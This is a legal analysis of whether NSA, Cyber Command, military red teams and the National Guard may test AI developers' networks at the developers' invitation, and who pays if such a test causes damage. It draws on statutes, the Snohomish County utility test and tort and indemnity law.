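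Nextgov's *New NSA-powered AI tool would help industry optimize cyberdefense testing* (2024) reported that General Timothy Haugh, who then led NSA and Cyber Command, announced the testing tool in July 2024. The tool, NodeZero, is made by the security company Horizon3.ai. It can imitate an outside attacker or a malicious employee, and it can repeat an attack to check that a fix has worked.

The free programme started with 200 companies and was expanding to 1,000 in 2025, according to SC Media's *Free NSA cyber services program expands* (2025). In its first year, it found 50,000 vulnerabilities in more than 20,000 hours of testing, and the companies had fixed 70% of them, though many of the flaws may have been minor. NSA's Bailey Bickley presented the first results at a security conference in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* quotes Bickley calling many contractors "under-resourced".

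NSA's operators don't carry out these penetration tests. The suppliers launch them, and Horizon3.ai handles enrolment, as the company explains in *Fortifying the Defense Industrial Base (DIB)*. Kristina Walter, who ran the collaboration centre, called the tool "essentially a commercial tool that a company can use" on its own network, according to MeriTalk. This arrangement avoids many of the legal problems because each supplier is attacking its own machines, while NSA chooses the product and arranges for the Defense Department to pay.

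NSA says it offers the free services because the Department of Defense has an interest in protecting military information on contractors' networks, but it cites no statute. The most likely legal basis is the Secretary of Defense's general responsibility for the security of the department's information, including under 10 U.S.C. 2224. Because NSA is part of the department, the Secretary can assign it some of that work.

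Any company that has an active Defense Department contract or subcontract, or access to the department's non-public information, is eligible. According to NSA (2024), the company must sign a framework agreement and can sometimes enrol in less than half an hour. It doesn't have to report security incidents to the collaboration centre, although its contracts may require it to report them to someone else.

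An AI developer with a defence contract therefore qualifies in general. It could ask NSA to examine its internet-facing machines and to share intelligence about foreign hackers. It might not get the automated testing, because NSA describes that as a service for small businesses and a leading AI developer isn't small. It could easily afford to buy the same product from Horizon3.ai, though.

The tool would also be a poor substitute for the eight-week test. It can find a weak password or an unpatched server and show how far an attacker could get from there, but it won't spend three weeks studying an administrator's habits or copy a particular foreign intelligence service's methods from classified reports.

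The Defense Department offers contractors something closer to a red team test through its Cyber Crime Center (DC3). DC3's *DoD Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Services* (2024) lists "adversary emulation", which may include penetration testing and fake phishing emails. Companies apply to DC3, not to NSA, but the service shows that the department thinks it may test a willing contractor's systems in this way. If it is right, the Secretary could presumably ask NSA to do similar work.

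NSA officials don't seem eager for a wider domestic role. Bickley said in a ClearanceJobs interview that the agency "rightly" lacks visibility into how foreign states attack companies' networks inside the United States. If the agency shares this view, it will probably prefer to give companies tools and warnings instead of sending in its operators.

### Which tests NSA can defend

NSA has its strongest case for testing a company's system when the company operates it on behalf of an agency and it counts as a national security system. The June memorandum expressly gives NSA the power to examine such systems, and NSA's security budget exists for this work.

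A hands-on test of a defense contractor's own network is also defensible if the network holds military information and the contractor has asked for the test. No statute expressly authorizes NSA to do this, but the purpose is clear and the Defense Department already offers similar services. The legal argument is weaker when the test has less to do with anything the military uses. A developer that sells the Pentagon a few chatbot subscriptions would be eligible for NSA's free services, but that sale would be a weak justification for an eight-week test attack on its training cluster.

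NSA can lend operators to a CISA test if CISA has the power to help the company and actually leads the test. If the company has no defence contract, this is legally safer than NSA testing it alone.

To test an AI developer that has no government contract, NSA would have to rely on the statute on guidance and the President's instruction to help. Together, these could justify an occasional joint test whose lessons went into the guidance. NSA could not defend a regular testing service for such developers under the public law.

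## Whether Cyber Command and military red teams have the power to test private companies

No public law clearly lets Cyber Command or a military red team test an ordinary American company's network, even at the company's invitation. Their legal position is weaker than NSA's because Congress has not told them to study how foreign states might steal AI technology. They can reasonably argue that they have authority if the military depends on the company's systems or if the test doubles as training. National Guard units can avoid much of the problem by working for a state governor, and a team in Washington State has tested an electricity utility this way.

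### Cyber Command's mission and operations

Since 2021, Cyber Command's founding statute, 10 U.S.C. 167b (*Unified combatant command for cyber operations*), has defined the command's principal mission as directing and coordinating military cyber operations "in collaboration with domestic and international partners". That phrase describes how the command should carry out military operations and doesn't add tests of companies to them, even though an AI developer that invites in a test team could reasonably call itself a domestic partner. The commander's listed functions, such as developing doctrine, training forces and preparing budgets, include no services for outsiders.

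Section 394, headed *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* in the U.S. Code, looks more promising. It tells the Secretary of Defense to prepare for cyber operations to defend the United States and, "when appropriately authorized to do so", to conduct them. These operations include responses to a foreign power's attacks on US persons, such as an AI developer incorporated in Delaware. The 2015 version covered only responses to attacks, but Congress widened it in 2018. A government lawyer could now argue that finding a company's weak points before a foreign intelligence service does counts as defending the United States.

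The rest of section 394 undermines that argument. The words "when appropriately authorized" imply that the power to approve an operation comes from elsewhere, such as another statute or the Constitution. Under subsection (e), the section does not itself "authorize specific military activities or operations".

Another problem with this argument is that section 394 doesn't mention consent. If defending the country included breaking into a willing company's network, it would also include breaking into an unwilling company's. Other laws would still restrict breaking in without consent, but Congress probably didn't intend section 394 to authorize it.

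The more specific powers Congress has given Cyber Command apply abroad. A 2018 act lets the President or the Secretary of Defense order action against sustained cyber attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, but only "in foreign cyberspace". A 2022 act has the same limit, even though it deals with attacks on American critical infrastructure, much of which private companies own.

Chesney, in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, thinks Congress wanted the 2018 act to remove doubts about powers the President probably already had, so operations outside the act's terms aren't necessarily illegal. Government lawyers have long held that the President may order military action short of war without asking Congress, and most cyber operations fall well short of war. But Chesney is writing about operations against foreign adversaries. A test that a company has invited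 involves no real adversary, so it is harder to base on the President's power as commander in chief.

In "hunt forward" missions, Cyber Command teams already visit partner countries, with their consent, to look for intruders on their networks. Chesney mentions missions in Macedonia, Ukraine and Montenegro. In 2021 Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to write a framework for these missions, covering how to choose them and what agreements the host country must sign. Cyber Command has no comparable statutory framework for helping a willing American company.

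Section 395 of the U.S. Code doesn't grant this power either. It requires the Secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations, but provides no "new authority" to conduct them. It covers operations meant to affect a foreign country or terrorist group, so it wouldn't apply to a test of a US company. The committees might hear about the test afterwards, because section 394 requires quarterly briefings on military operations in cyberspace.

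### Systems that the military depends on

The most useful provision in Title 10 of the U.S. Code is section 2224, *Defense Information Assurance Program*. Congress enacted it in 1999 to protect the Defense Department's own information and networks. But the Secretary of Defense's strategy for the programme must include a vulnerability assessment of "supporting non-defense information infrastructures" essential to military operations. The Secretary must also coordinate protective measures with representatives of essential national systems, and develop a way to plan joint exercises with the outside organisations responsible for those systems.

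Congress evidently expected the Defense Department to take an interest in a private telephone network, for example, if its bases depend on it. An assessment under section 2224 could include a red team test, since breaking in is a standard way to assess a network's weaknesses, but interviews and a document review would also satisfy the section. The section supports a test if the owner agrees and the military depends on the system. It doesn't give the military a right to enter a system without the owner's consent, and it doesn't cover companies whose failure wouldn't affect military operations.

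An AI developer might meet that condition for part of its network. If commanders came to rely on its model every day, the computers that run the model for them could be essential. The training cluster in the eight-week test is a harder case. If a thief copied the model weights, the military could still use the original. The theft might greatly help a foreign military, but section 2224 is mainly about keeping the US military's own information and systems safe and working.

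More recent statutes on working with companies have provided only for simulated attacks. In 2018 Congress ordered a pilot programme to model cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, drawing on exercises that the Army Cyber Institute had run with New York and Houston. In 2024 it ordered regular tabletop exercises with the defense industrial base, in which participants talk through an imaginary attack. Congress wanted these attacks to reflect what current and potential adversaries can do.

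Congress has also expressly permitted a much smaller kind of help. A 2023 act allows the Secretary of Defense to give private electricity companies some technology for detecting attacks on industrial equipment. If the department needed a statute to share that technology, it would presumably also need one to break into a company's live systems. As with CISA's statute, though, Congress may only have been confirming a power that the department already had.

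### The red teams' own rules

Military red teams work under Instruction 8585.01, which the Department of Defense issued in January 2024. The teams that NSA certifies and Cyber Command accredits have three roles. They test systems that the department is buying, assess networks already in use, and play the enemy in exercises.

The instruction authorises them to operate "across DoDIN boundaries", meaning boundaries inside the DoDIN between the parts that different military organisations run. The phrase doesn't cover crossing from the department's network into somebody else's. A team that works on another organisation's part needs explicit authorisation from Cyber Command's commander. For each test, it also needs permission from the official the organisation has made responsible for accepting risks to the system, and an AI developer has no such official.

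The instruction contains no procedure for testing a company outside the DoDIN. It doesn't forbid such a test, and the department could write a separate procedure. However, an instruction can only tell the teams how to use powers the department already has. This one cites section 2224 among its legal bases, so whether the teams can test such a company still depends on what that section authorizes.

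Some of its rules would suit a company badly. Assessment reports go to the department's chief information security officer, and many developers would not want a list of their weaknesses circulating in the Pentagon. After a test, the organisation must also reset its network, which includes destroying its records of the red team's internet addresses and technical signatures. That makes sense for a military unit that will face the same team next year, but a developer would probably prefer to keep anything that might help it recognise a real attacker using similar methods.

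A company would also be competing with the department's own needs, so even a developer with a sound legal case could wait a long time. Military organisations must report unmet red team requests each year, and in 2023 Congress ordered a plan to give the teams enough capacity to meet demand across the department.

### Why the choice between Title 10 and Title 50 matters

Lawyers have argued for years about whether secret military cyber operations belong under Title 10 or Title 50, a dispute that began with operations abroad. Covert action requires a written finding by the President and notice to the intelligence committees, but the law exempts "traditional military activities", and there was no agreement on whether hacking qualified. Chesney describes how this uncertainty slowed the approval of operations until Congress intervened.

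In 2018 Congress classed clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities, even when the government hides its part in them. They therefore no longer need a presidential finding, but the President or the Secretary of Defense must authorise them. Reports on them go to the armed services committees instead of the intelligence committees.

Covert action means secretly influencing events abroad, so a test of an American company isn't covert action under Title 10 or Title 50. The choice of title still affects who supervises the test and how the law protects the operators. The intelligence committees have the main claim to oversee a test that NSA runs as an intelligence agency, while the armed services committees oversee one that Cyber Command runs as a military activity. NSA's operators may be able to use the CFAA's exception for intelligence agencies, but Cyber Command's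 probably can't.

Stonehouse (2016), a naval officer, argued in *A Framework for Synthesizing the United States Code* that officials exaggerate the barrier between the titles of the US Code. He found that the titles rarely exclude one another and that agencies have long worked together under several at once. In his view, the real problems concern congressional oversight, money and who is responsible. He seems right, and responsibility matters in a test because the same general leads NSA and Cyber Command and could in principle decide afterwards which organisation had been in charge. The rules of engagement should therefore name the responsible organisation and its legal authority before anyone accesses the network.

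Title 10 is sometimes presented as a way around surveillance law. *Coming Soon?* (Healey and Rosenzweig, 2025) argues that a President could order military cyber operations against people in the United States by calling them part of an invasion. The article says FISA applies only to intelligence operations under Title 50, but acknowledges that no court has ruled on whether such laws bind the military in those circumstances.

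That description overstates the military's legal freedom, at least for a test. FISA's definition of electronic surveillance doesn't depend on which title of the U.S. Code officials are acting under. An Army team that records a developer's network traffic needs the employees' consent, just as an NSA team does.

### The Posse Comitatus Act

The best-known limit on the military at home is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, now 18 U.S.C. 1385, which makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps or Space Force to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*, courts have applied the act to National Guard members in federal service and to the armed forces' civilian employees. The act probably does not apply outside the United States.

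In *Posse Comitatus Guidance*, Air Force lawyers analyze an activity by asking whether the Posse Comitatus Act covers the place and people involved, whether the activity would execute the laws, and whether an exception applies. A test of an AI developer by soldiers in Maryland plainly meets the first condition.

Testing a willing company should not count as enforcing the law. Courts have asked whether soldiers took a direct part in police work, pervaded the activities of the civilian police, or subjected civilians to military power that was "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory". Soldiers who test a willing company aren't investigating anybody, and they don't compel the company to do anything, because it can end the test at any time. Employees who don't know about the test have less choice, but nobody is enforcing a law against them.

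A company's consent would not make every test lawful. Suppose the FBI suspects an engineer of stealing model weights and asks an Army red team to look through the engineer's files while testing the company's network. The soldiers would be using the test to conduct a police search. Section 275 of Title 10 separately requires the Secretary of Defense to stop service members from taking a direct part in searches, seizures and arrests unless another law permits it. The team should refuse the request, and the rules of engagement should require it to do so.

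Compulsory testing would also change the answer. If a regulator could fine a developer for failing a test, soldiers who ran the test would be helping to enforce a regulation, and Congress would have to authorize that expressly.

Some military writers have treated the act as a serious obstacle to cyber defence. *DoD Computer Network Operations* called for Congress to amend or rescind it so that the military could operate against every necessary target. Hosler suggested relying instead on the Insurrection Act, which lets the President use troops at home in certain emergencies. Both papers were about fighting attackers. Testing a company's security with its consent requires neither a change to the act nor use of the Insurrection Act.

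The act may still lead a cautious commander to turn down a lawful test because it looks like domestic military activity. The Congressional Research Service knows of only a handful of prosecutions and says compliance usually results from the military's own restraint. *U.S. Military and Civil Infrastructure Protection* tried to counter this caution by explaining to legal advisers how much discretion commanders have to help protect information systems.

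Some caution is justified. Healey and Rosenzweig (2025), in *Cyber Operations on Domestic Networks Redux*, feared that troop deployments in American cities would lead to military hacking of domestic political groups. They thought the Posse Comitatus Act probably limited such operations, but that the President could try to get around it by invoking the Insurrection Act. A developer's employees may share that fear, and some may object to any arrangement that gives Cyber Command practice inside American networks.

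### Support to civil authorities

The military often helps civilian agencies, such as after hurricanes, but the rules for this work generally require a request from a civil authority, meaning a federal, state, local or tribal government. An AI developer that wanted the military to test its security would have to persuade an agency such as CISA to ask on its behalf.

Most of the legal bases that Davis and Biller list are for situations where something has already gone wrong. Immediate response authority lets a local commander act without waiting for higher approval to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great damage to property. The Stafford Act concerns disasters and emergencies. Defense support to cyber incident response is for responding to an incident, but a planned test takes place before one. The exception is the Economy Act, which would let CISA pay for military testers on the same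 conditions as for NSA testers.

Troops under Northern Command, which defends the US homeland, can't do jobs that would take revenue from private companies, according to DVIDS's *Strict Laws, Policies Frame Northcom, NORAD Operations*. So, as under the Economy Act, the military would have to offer something that commercial testers can't.

Congress allowed more direct support in section 1650 of the defence authorisation act for 2019, which let the Secretary of Defense "provide, detail, or assign technical" staff to Homeland Security to help protect critical infrastructure, as Inside Defense reported when the act became law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5515* (2018) contained what seems to be an earlier version, a pilot programme to strengthen critical infrastructure security.

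Section 1650 provided personnel to Homeland Security but left the work and the legal powers with that civilian department. This is a sensible model for testing companies. Military operators could work on a CISA team under CISA's powers. But Congress planned the Section 1650 pilot to run only through 2022, so a similar loan of personnel now would probably need another legal basis.

Like CISA's statute, the pilot is modest evidence that the military needs Congress's permission to help companies. But agencies normally pay for the staff they borrow, so Congress may only have wanted to spare Homeland Security that cost.

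### Testing as training

The armed services may have a better argument in 10 U.S.C. 2012, which allows military units to help outside organisations when the help is "incidental to military training". For example, Army engineers can build a road for a town if they need practice building roads. A red team needs practice breaking into unfamiliar networks, and an AI developer's cluster would provide it.

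Section 2012 covers government bodies, certain charities and any other organisation that the Secretary of Defense approves individually, so the Secretary could approve an AI developer. The developer would have to specifically request the test, which would have to meet a genuine training need without adding much to the cost of training. The military's help must also be unavailable from a commercial firm on reasonable terms, unless the firm that would otherwise do the work agrees to let the military do it.

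In 2016 the Deputy Secretary of Defense issued a memorandum on this kind of cyber help. Tuohy (2016), then commander of the Washington Air National Guard, welcomed it in a speech but cautioned that it was no "blank check". It strictly defined who could receive help and set a strict approval process.

Section 2012 looks like the best existing route for an Army, Navy or Air Force red team to test a company with no military contract. It would justify an occasional test by a team that had something to learn, but not a permanent testing program for AI developers, because the training would be incidental to the testing. It also suits the military services better than Cyber Command, since it gives the power to the secretaries of the military departments.

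### The Snohomish County test

The clearest example of a military team testing an outside organisation is the Washington National Guard's test of the Snohomish County Public Utility District, which supplies electricity north of Seattle. The utility invited the Guard to look for weaknesses in its network, and accounts date the test to 2014 or 2015. CyberScoop's *Power grid cyber deal between utility and National Guard hailed as model* identifies the unit as the Air Guard's 262nd Network Warfare Squadron.

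The governor directed the Guard to carry out the test at the utility's request. Its members served on state active duty and used state equipment and software. Tuohy said this avoided any conflict with the rules on spending federal money. It also avoided the Posse Comitatus Act, which doesn't apply to Guard members working for a governor.

The legal work took far longer than the test. The Guard and the utility spent almost two years reaching a memorandum of agreement, with non-disclosure agreements and detailed rules of engagement. The Lexington Institute, a think tank that hosted Tuohy's speech, reported that the project also needed letters from the governor and the head of the state's Guard. The test seems to have been small. DVIDS's *Cyber Mission Assurance Team builds strong relationship with public utilities district* describes a two-man team that worked evenings for two weeks.

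The utility's operating network held up well against direct attack, so the testers sent deceptive emails to its staff. About half the people they targeted fell for them. The testers then worked their way from the email system to the software that controls electricity equipment.

The Guard members reached only a test version of that software and could not have cut off anybody's power. The utility had used a federal grant to build a laboratory with a virtual copy of its whole network, where the Guard could run its attacks. The utility's chief information officer, Ben Beberness, said the Guard had shown his staff that things they thought impossible were possible. The Guard members learned what a utility's network looks like, and left the repairs to the utility and its commercial suppliers.

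The utility reportedly called the Guard several times after the test about apparent intrusions. Guard members carried out another penetration test with the utility in August 2021, shown in photographs in *Cyber Mission Assurance Team builds strong relationship with public utilities district* (Siemandel, 2021). By then the Washington Guard had a team for studying risks to infrastructure that military bases rely on, which the National Guard described as critical infrastructure "outside the gate". The Snohomish utility supplies a naval station, so testing it is close to the purpose of section 2224.

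### Using the Guard to test an AI developer

The Snohomish test shows that a military team can test a willing organisation safely and usefully, but it is a weaker precedent for testing leading AI developers. The utility was publicly owned, and according to the Lexington Institute, the organisers reasoned that the Guard could help a public utility in its home state but not a private one, because the Guard must not compete with private business. They also noted that the utility was small and could not afford commercial prices. Leading AI developers are private companies that can afford those prices.

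A governor would therefore need state law that allows the Guard to help private companies, and money to pay for it. State legislatures could provide both more easily than Congress could rewrite Title 10. But a developer may have its offices in California and its cluster in Texas, and a California unit on state active duty has no automatic authority to operate in Texas. Unless the two states agreed on the test, the unit would have to leave the cluster out of it.

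An AI developer would also find it difficult to provide a virtual copy for testing. The utility could afford to let the Guard attack a replica of its control systems, but a full replica of a large AI cluster would be extremely expensive. The developer could instead copy the software that controls access to the weights and let the testers attack that.

Finally, a state test could lack much of what makes military testers attractive. Many Guard members are very skilled and have civilian careers in technology. But on state active duty they can't assume they may use federal tools or classified reports on foreign hackers, and the Snohomish team used neither federal equipment nor federal software. If the testers don't have that intelligence, a developer might do just as well to hire a good commercial firm.

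## Who pays if a test causes damage

The company that asked for the test would probably bear most of the loss. A federal agency generally can't promise in advance to pay for whatever its testers break, and testers often require the customer to accept the risk. The government may still have to pay afterwards, because several laws let people claim compensation for harm that federal employees cause. But those laws have limits that could easily apply to a claim over a network test.

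### What can go wrong

The simplest accident is an outage. Suppose the developer in the eight-week test rents 50,000 processors at $2 an hour each, for a total of $100,000 an hour whether or not it uses them. If the operators crash the software that assigns work to the processors and they sit idle for 72 hours, the developer wastes $7.2 million in rent, not counting any claims by customers.

A corrupted training run could cost more. Developers save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a failure. If a tester's change damages the run and the engineers don't notice for a week, they have to go back to the last undamaged copy and repeat a week's work, which costs $16.8 million.

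Testers could leak customers' data by copying it to a badly protected machine. They could also lose control of a tool that spreads by itself. In 2017 Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world, partly by using a leaked NSA attack tool. The drug company Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion.

Finally, testers may leave a weakness open for a real attacker. They install software and create accounts and can forget to remove them, as seems to have happened with the web shell that CISA's team found. If an attacker had used that web shell first, the organisation might have struggled to prove who was responsible.

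### Why an agency can't promise to cover every loss

A commercial tester can agree to indemnify its client, meaning to pay for the client's losses. Federal officials usually can't, because the Antideficiency Act bars them from spending, or promising to spend, more than Congress has provided. An agency can't know in advance what an open-ended promise will cost, so it can't be sure of having enough money to keep the promise. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006) treats such a promise as a violation unless a statute expressly allows it.

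The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Anti-Deficiency Act Implications of Consent by Government Employees* (2012) applied this rule to much smaller promises. Commerce Department employees had signed up for websites, including a library of free photographs, whose terms required users to cover the sites' losses. The office concluded that an employee with authority to make contracts would violate the act by accepting those terms, while one without that authority would not, because the promise would not bind the government. Nobody could enforce the promise in either case, so a senior officer's signature alone is not enough reason for a developer to rely on an indemnity.

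Courts are unlikely to infer an indemnity either. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), companies that had made Agent Orange, a defoliant used in the Vietnam War, sued the government to recover what they had paid to settle with veterans. The Supreme Court found no implied promise to reimburse them, partly because the Antideficiency Act would have barred officials from making one.

Officials can promise to pay for damage up to a limit if that limit is fixed when they sign and they have enough money available to cover it. For example, an agency with $1 million to spare could promise a developer up to that amount.

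An agency could instead promise to pay out of whatever money it has left when the loss occurs. GAO once recommended that wording, but later agreed with a critic that the promise might be illusory, since the account could be empty by then. GAO also warned that one very large payment could use up an agency's appropriation for the rest of the year. It now advises against open-ended indemnities even with this limit.

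The Antideficiency Act restricts what officials may promise, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering the government to pay. The Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation created by Congress, pays many court judgments and settlements, so a developer who wins in court can collect even if the agency has no money left.

### The Federal Tort Claims Act

Until 1946, a person harmed by a careless federal employee generally had to ask Congress to pass a private bill. The Federal Tort Claims Act now lets people sue the United States for negligence and some other wrongs, under the law of the state where the wrong occurred. The government paid about $525 million under the act in fiscal year 2022, according to Contino and Kuersten's *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (2023). In one case, courts awarded more than $100 million over FBI misconduct that helped imprison innocent men.

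State law would be the developer's first obstacle. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses that involve no injury or physical damage, such as losses from idle processors. Corrupted data might count as damaged property, but courts have disagreed about this. State law also often stops people from suing over a risk they knowingly accepted, and the developer asked for the test.

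The second difficulty is the act's exception for policy discretion, which Contino and Kuersten describe as one of the most frequently litigated. It bars a claim if the employee had a choice of a kind that involves public policy. The exception would probably cover a decision to test a live cluster instead of a copy, because officials would have to weigh realism against cost and danger. It would probably also cover an NSA decision to keep a software flaw secret for intelligence purposes, even if a thief later used the flaw against the developer.

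It is less clear whether the discretion exception protects an operator who types the wrong address. The closest analogy is a 2017 raid in Atlanta in which FBI agents relied on a GPS device and broke into the wrong family's house. The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) explains that the Supreme Court revived the family's lawsuit but told the appeals court to consider whether the exception barred it. Two justices doubted that Congress had meant to protect choices like these, because they did not seem to involve policy.

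Thanawala (2026) reported in *Appeals court says Atlanta family cannot take the government to trial* that the appeals court ruled for the government in October under an exception to the act, presumably the one for discretion. The judges were following their court's earlier decisions, which they encouraged the full court to reconsider.

Other courts have read the exception more narrowly. In *Coulthurst v. United States* (2000), the federal appeals court in New York held that it would not apply if a prison official had inspected gym equipment carelessly or lazily. A developer's chance of recovering its losses could therefore depend on which court hears the case.

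Before the test, the developer can improve its chances by asking the agency to issue the most important rules of engagement as binding orders to its staff, using "must" instead of "should". The exception doesn't apply if a federal statute, regulation or policy told the employee exactly what to do. An operator who ignored an order to stay off the scheduling server would have had no discretion to exercise. The same rule is less certain to count if it appears only in an agreement with the developer.

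Another exception bars claims for certain deliberate wrongs, including deceit and interference with contracts. It could defeat a claim based on a deceptive email the testers sent to an employee. The act also doesn't cover claims that arise in a foreign country, which could matter if part of the cluster is abroad.

### Contractors and the National Guard

The Tort Claims Act covers federal employees and members of the armed forces, but not independent contractors. If NSA hired a company to run the test, the developer would normally have to sue that company. Courts mainly ask whether the government could control the contractor's daily work in detail, so a private specialist who works on an NSA team and takes orders from its leader might count as an employee.

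Contractors can sometimes defend themselves by showing that they followed the government's instructions. The Supreme Court limited that defence in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). An Afghan working under Fluor, a military contractor, had carried out a suicide bombing at an American base, and the Army blamed Fluor's poor supervision. The Court held 6–3 that federal law did not block a wounded soldier's claims against Fluor, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue.

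The case concerned a war zone, but the same reasoning would apply more easily to a test in Texas. A contractor might have a defence if it crashed the cluster by following NSA's precise instructions, but would not if it had gone outside the agreed scope. The developer might therefore find it easier to recover its losses from a contractor than from the government, if the contractor had enough money or insurance and the developer had not waived the claim in the test agreement.

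Members of the National Guard count as federal employees only during certain kinds of federal training or duty. If a Guard unit on state active duty causes the outage, the developer would have to seek payment under the state's own claims law. Some states cap what they pay, and the cap may be far below $7.2 million.

### The Military Claims Act

The Military Claims Act could suit a developer better because it can cover accidents that are nobody's fault. The U.S. Code's *Property loss; personal injury or death* lets the armed services pay for damage that their people cause or that is otherwise "incident to noncombat activities". The Secretary of Defense has the same power when the damage involves the department's other civilian employees, which would include NSA's. The act would not cover a test that CISA ran with its own staff.

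Congress set the current ceiling of $100,000 in 1984, according to the U.S. Code's amendment notes, but a claimant can receive more. If the Secretary finds that a larger claim has merit, the department can pay $100,000 and send the rest to the Treasury for payment from the Judgment Fund. For the 72-hour outage, the department would then pay $100,000 and the fund would pay $7.1 million.

The U.S. Code doesn't allow payment of a noncombat claim if the Tort Claims Act covers it. In *Claims not payable*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Air Force interprets the two as not overlapping, because the Tort Claims Act requires fault while a noncombat claim requires only causation and damage. The Air Force can also pay a noncombat claim that the exception for discretionary decisions would otherwise bar. A developer might therefore do better by arguing that the exercise itself caused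 the outage than by accusing an operator of carelessness.

Military regulations have traditionally used "noncombat activities" to mean work that is essentially military and has little civilian parallel, such as manoeuvres and missile firing. Commercial firms run penetration tests every day, so a claims officer could say that a test doesn't qualify. The developer could answer that the team was training to fight foreign hackers and used tools that no commercial firm has. That answer would be strongest if the military had justified the test as training under 10 U.S.C. 2012.

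The Air Force's rule also excludes claims that the claimant could enforce under a contract, claims for interference with contract rights, and claims whose payment would not be in the country's interest. The act says that the Secretary "may" pay, so a developer whose claim is denied has little chance of persuading a court to intervene. Relying on this money when planning a test would be a mistake, but a developer that suffers a loss should still apply for it.

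### Contract and property claims

The rules of engagement might be a contract. If they are, and the agency breaks a promise in them to stay off certain machines, the developer could sue for damages in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large money claims against the government other than tort claims. A promise to obey limits is much less likely to violate the Antideficiency Act than a promise to cover every loss.

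The developer would have to show that both sides meant to make a binding contract, that each gave something in return, and that the official who signed had authority. If the test is free, it is less obvious that the developer gave something in return, but access to a leading developer's network is valuable to a team that needs practice. The agreement should state what each side is giving. It should also say that the developer can claim damages for breach, because government lawyers may otherwise describe the rules as only a plan for the test.

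Courts tend to award damages for direct losses, such as the cost of repairing a server, more readily than for lost profits. If the developer lost customers because a model was delayed, the government would argue that the loss was too speculative or remote.

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A taking normally involves an invasion that the government intended or that was the natural result of what it authorised. An accidental crash is neither, and the developer had invited the testers in. The data centre's owner might have a better claim if the agency deliberately used the owner's equipment without permission. But officials who act entirely outside their authority generally don't take property on the government's behalf, so an agency that had no power to run the test could argue that its own lack of authority defeats the claim.

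### Whether the testers have to pay

Operators have strong protection against ordinary negligence claims. Since 1988, the government has replaced federal employees as the defendant in lawsuits over accidents they cause at work, and it can't recover the money from them afterwards. Employees stay protected even if an exception to the Tort Claims Act leaves the victim with nothing. A sergeant who crashes a company's computer cluster while following the test plan should therefore not have to pay damages personally.

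The protection doesn't cover lawsuits over violations of the Constitution or a federal statute. Picard's warning that service members could be sued personally under the CFAA therefore still matters if a team exceeds the consent it has. In the Atlanta case, the appeals court let the family continue its constitutional claim against the agent who led the raid. But the Supreme Court has been very reluctant to allow such claims in new settings, particularly where national security is involved.

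Customers whose messages are leaked may be able to sue the government instead. Under 18 U.S.C. 2712, they can each recover at least $10,000 if officials wilfully violated the Wiretap Act or the Stored Communications Act, but not if the violation was an innocent mistake. If operators knowingly opened thousands of customers' conversations without authority, the minimum payments alone could exceed the cost of the outage.

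### Indemnities that Congress has allowed

Congress has made exceptions to the rule against open-ended indemnities, mainly for dangerous defence work. None of them fits an ordinary network test well.

Public Law 85-804, a 1958 act, lets the President authorise defence agencies to make contracts on unusual terms when this would help national defence. Agencies use it to indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks, such as an explosion of rocket fuel. An agency can promise more than Congress has currently appropriated. The standard clause covers claims by third parties and the loss of use of the contractor's own property, but not lost profits.

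A developer with a defence contract could ask the Pentagon to add this clause for a test. It would have to persuade senior officials that breaking into its network is unusually hazardous, which would be difficult because commercial testers do similar work with ordinary insurance. It might succeed if the test involved computers the military depends on, since a mistake could interrupt a military operation. A developer with no government contract could not use the clause, because it would have no contract to add it to. A commercial firm that the Pentagon hired to run tests could seek the same protection, but the clause would then protect the firm instead of the developer.

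Under 10 U.S.C. 3861, the Army, Navy and Air Force can indemnify research contractors against risks that the contract defines as unusually hazardous. The indemnity covers both damage to the contractor's property and other people's claims, to the extent that insurance doesn't. The statute could apply if the Air Force paid a developer to build new protection for model weights and then attacked it as part of the research. It would not apply to a routine test. NSA and Cyber Command are not military departments, so one of the services would have to make the contract.

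The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits lawsuits but does not promise payment. If the Department of Homeland Security approves a product or service that helps prevent or respond to terrorism, the Act caps the seller's liability at an agreed amount of insurance. The cap applies only to claims arising from an act that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as terrorism, so it does not cover an outage that a government team causes by accident during a test.

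The SAFETY Act might still help indirectly. A testing firm or a developer could seek approval for a security programme that includes regular red team tests. If terrorists later attacked the developer, the act could limit some lawsuits claiming that the programme had been inadequate. But a foreign intelligence service copying model weights might not count as terrorism, so the act might not cover the theft that AI developers most fear.

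### Who bears the risk under real test agreements

The nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS), which works closely with state and local governments, makes its customers acknowledge that testing a live system is risky and may leave some services unavailable. Its testers agree not to view customers' data intentionally, and to destroy without review any personal data they capture. CISA has used similar terms for its free vulnerability scans, which are much less intrusive than a red team test. Under those terms, the organisation being scanned accepts all risks to its systems, and CISA gives no warranties.

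These terms are understandable for a free service, since an agency that helps hundreds of small organisations could not afford to insure each of them. A leading AI developer has far more to lose than they do, but it also has more bargaining power if the government wants the test as much as the company does.

Government lawyers may also ask for a hold-harmless clause, in which the developer agrees not to bring claims against the agency. A clause that covers "risks inherent in an agreed test" would still let the developer sue if operators ignored the agreed scope, but one that covers "any loss however caused" might prevent such a suit.

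A clause that also required the developer to indemnify the agency would be worse, because the developer could have to pay for harm that government operators did to other companies. In *United States v. Seckinger* (1970), the Supreme Court refused to make a contractor pay for the government's own negligence because the construction contract did not clearly require it. A developer could not count on that ruling if its clause clearly covered the government's negligence.

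### Cyber insurance

An ordinary cyber insurance policy may not cover an outage caused by an invited attack. Many policies pay for business interruption after "unauthorised" access, but the developer authorised this access. Some also cover accidental system failures, which would be the better basis for a claim. Both kinds of cover usually have a waiting period of several hours.

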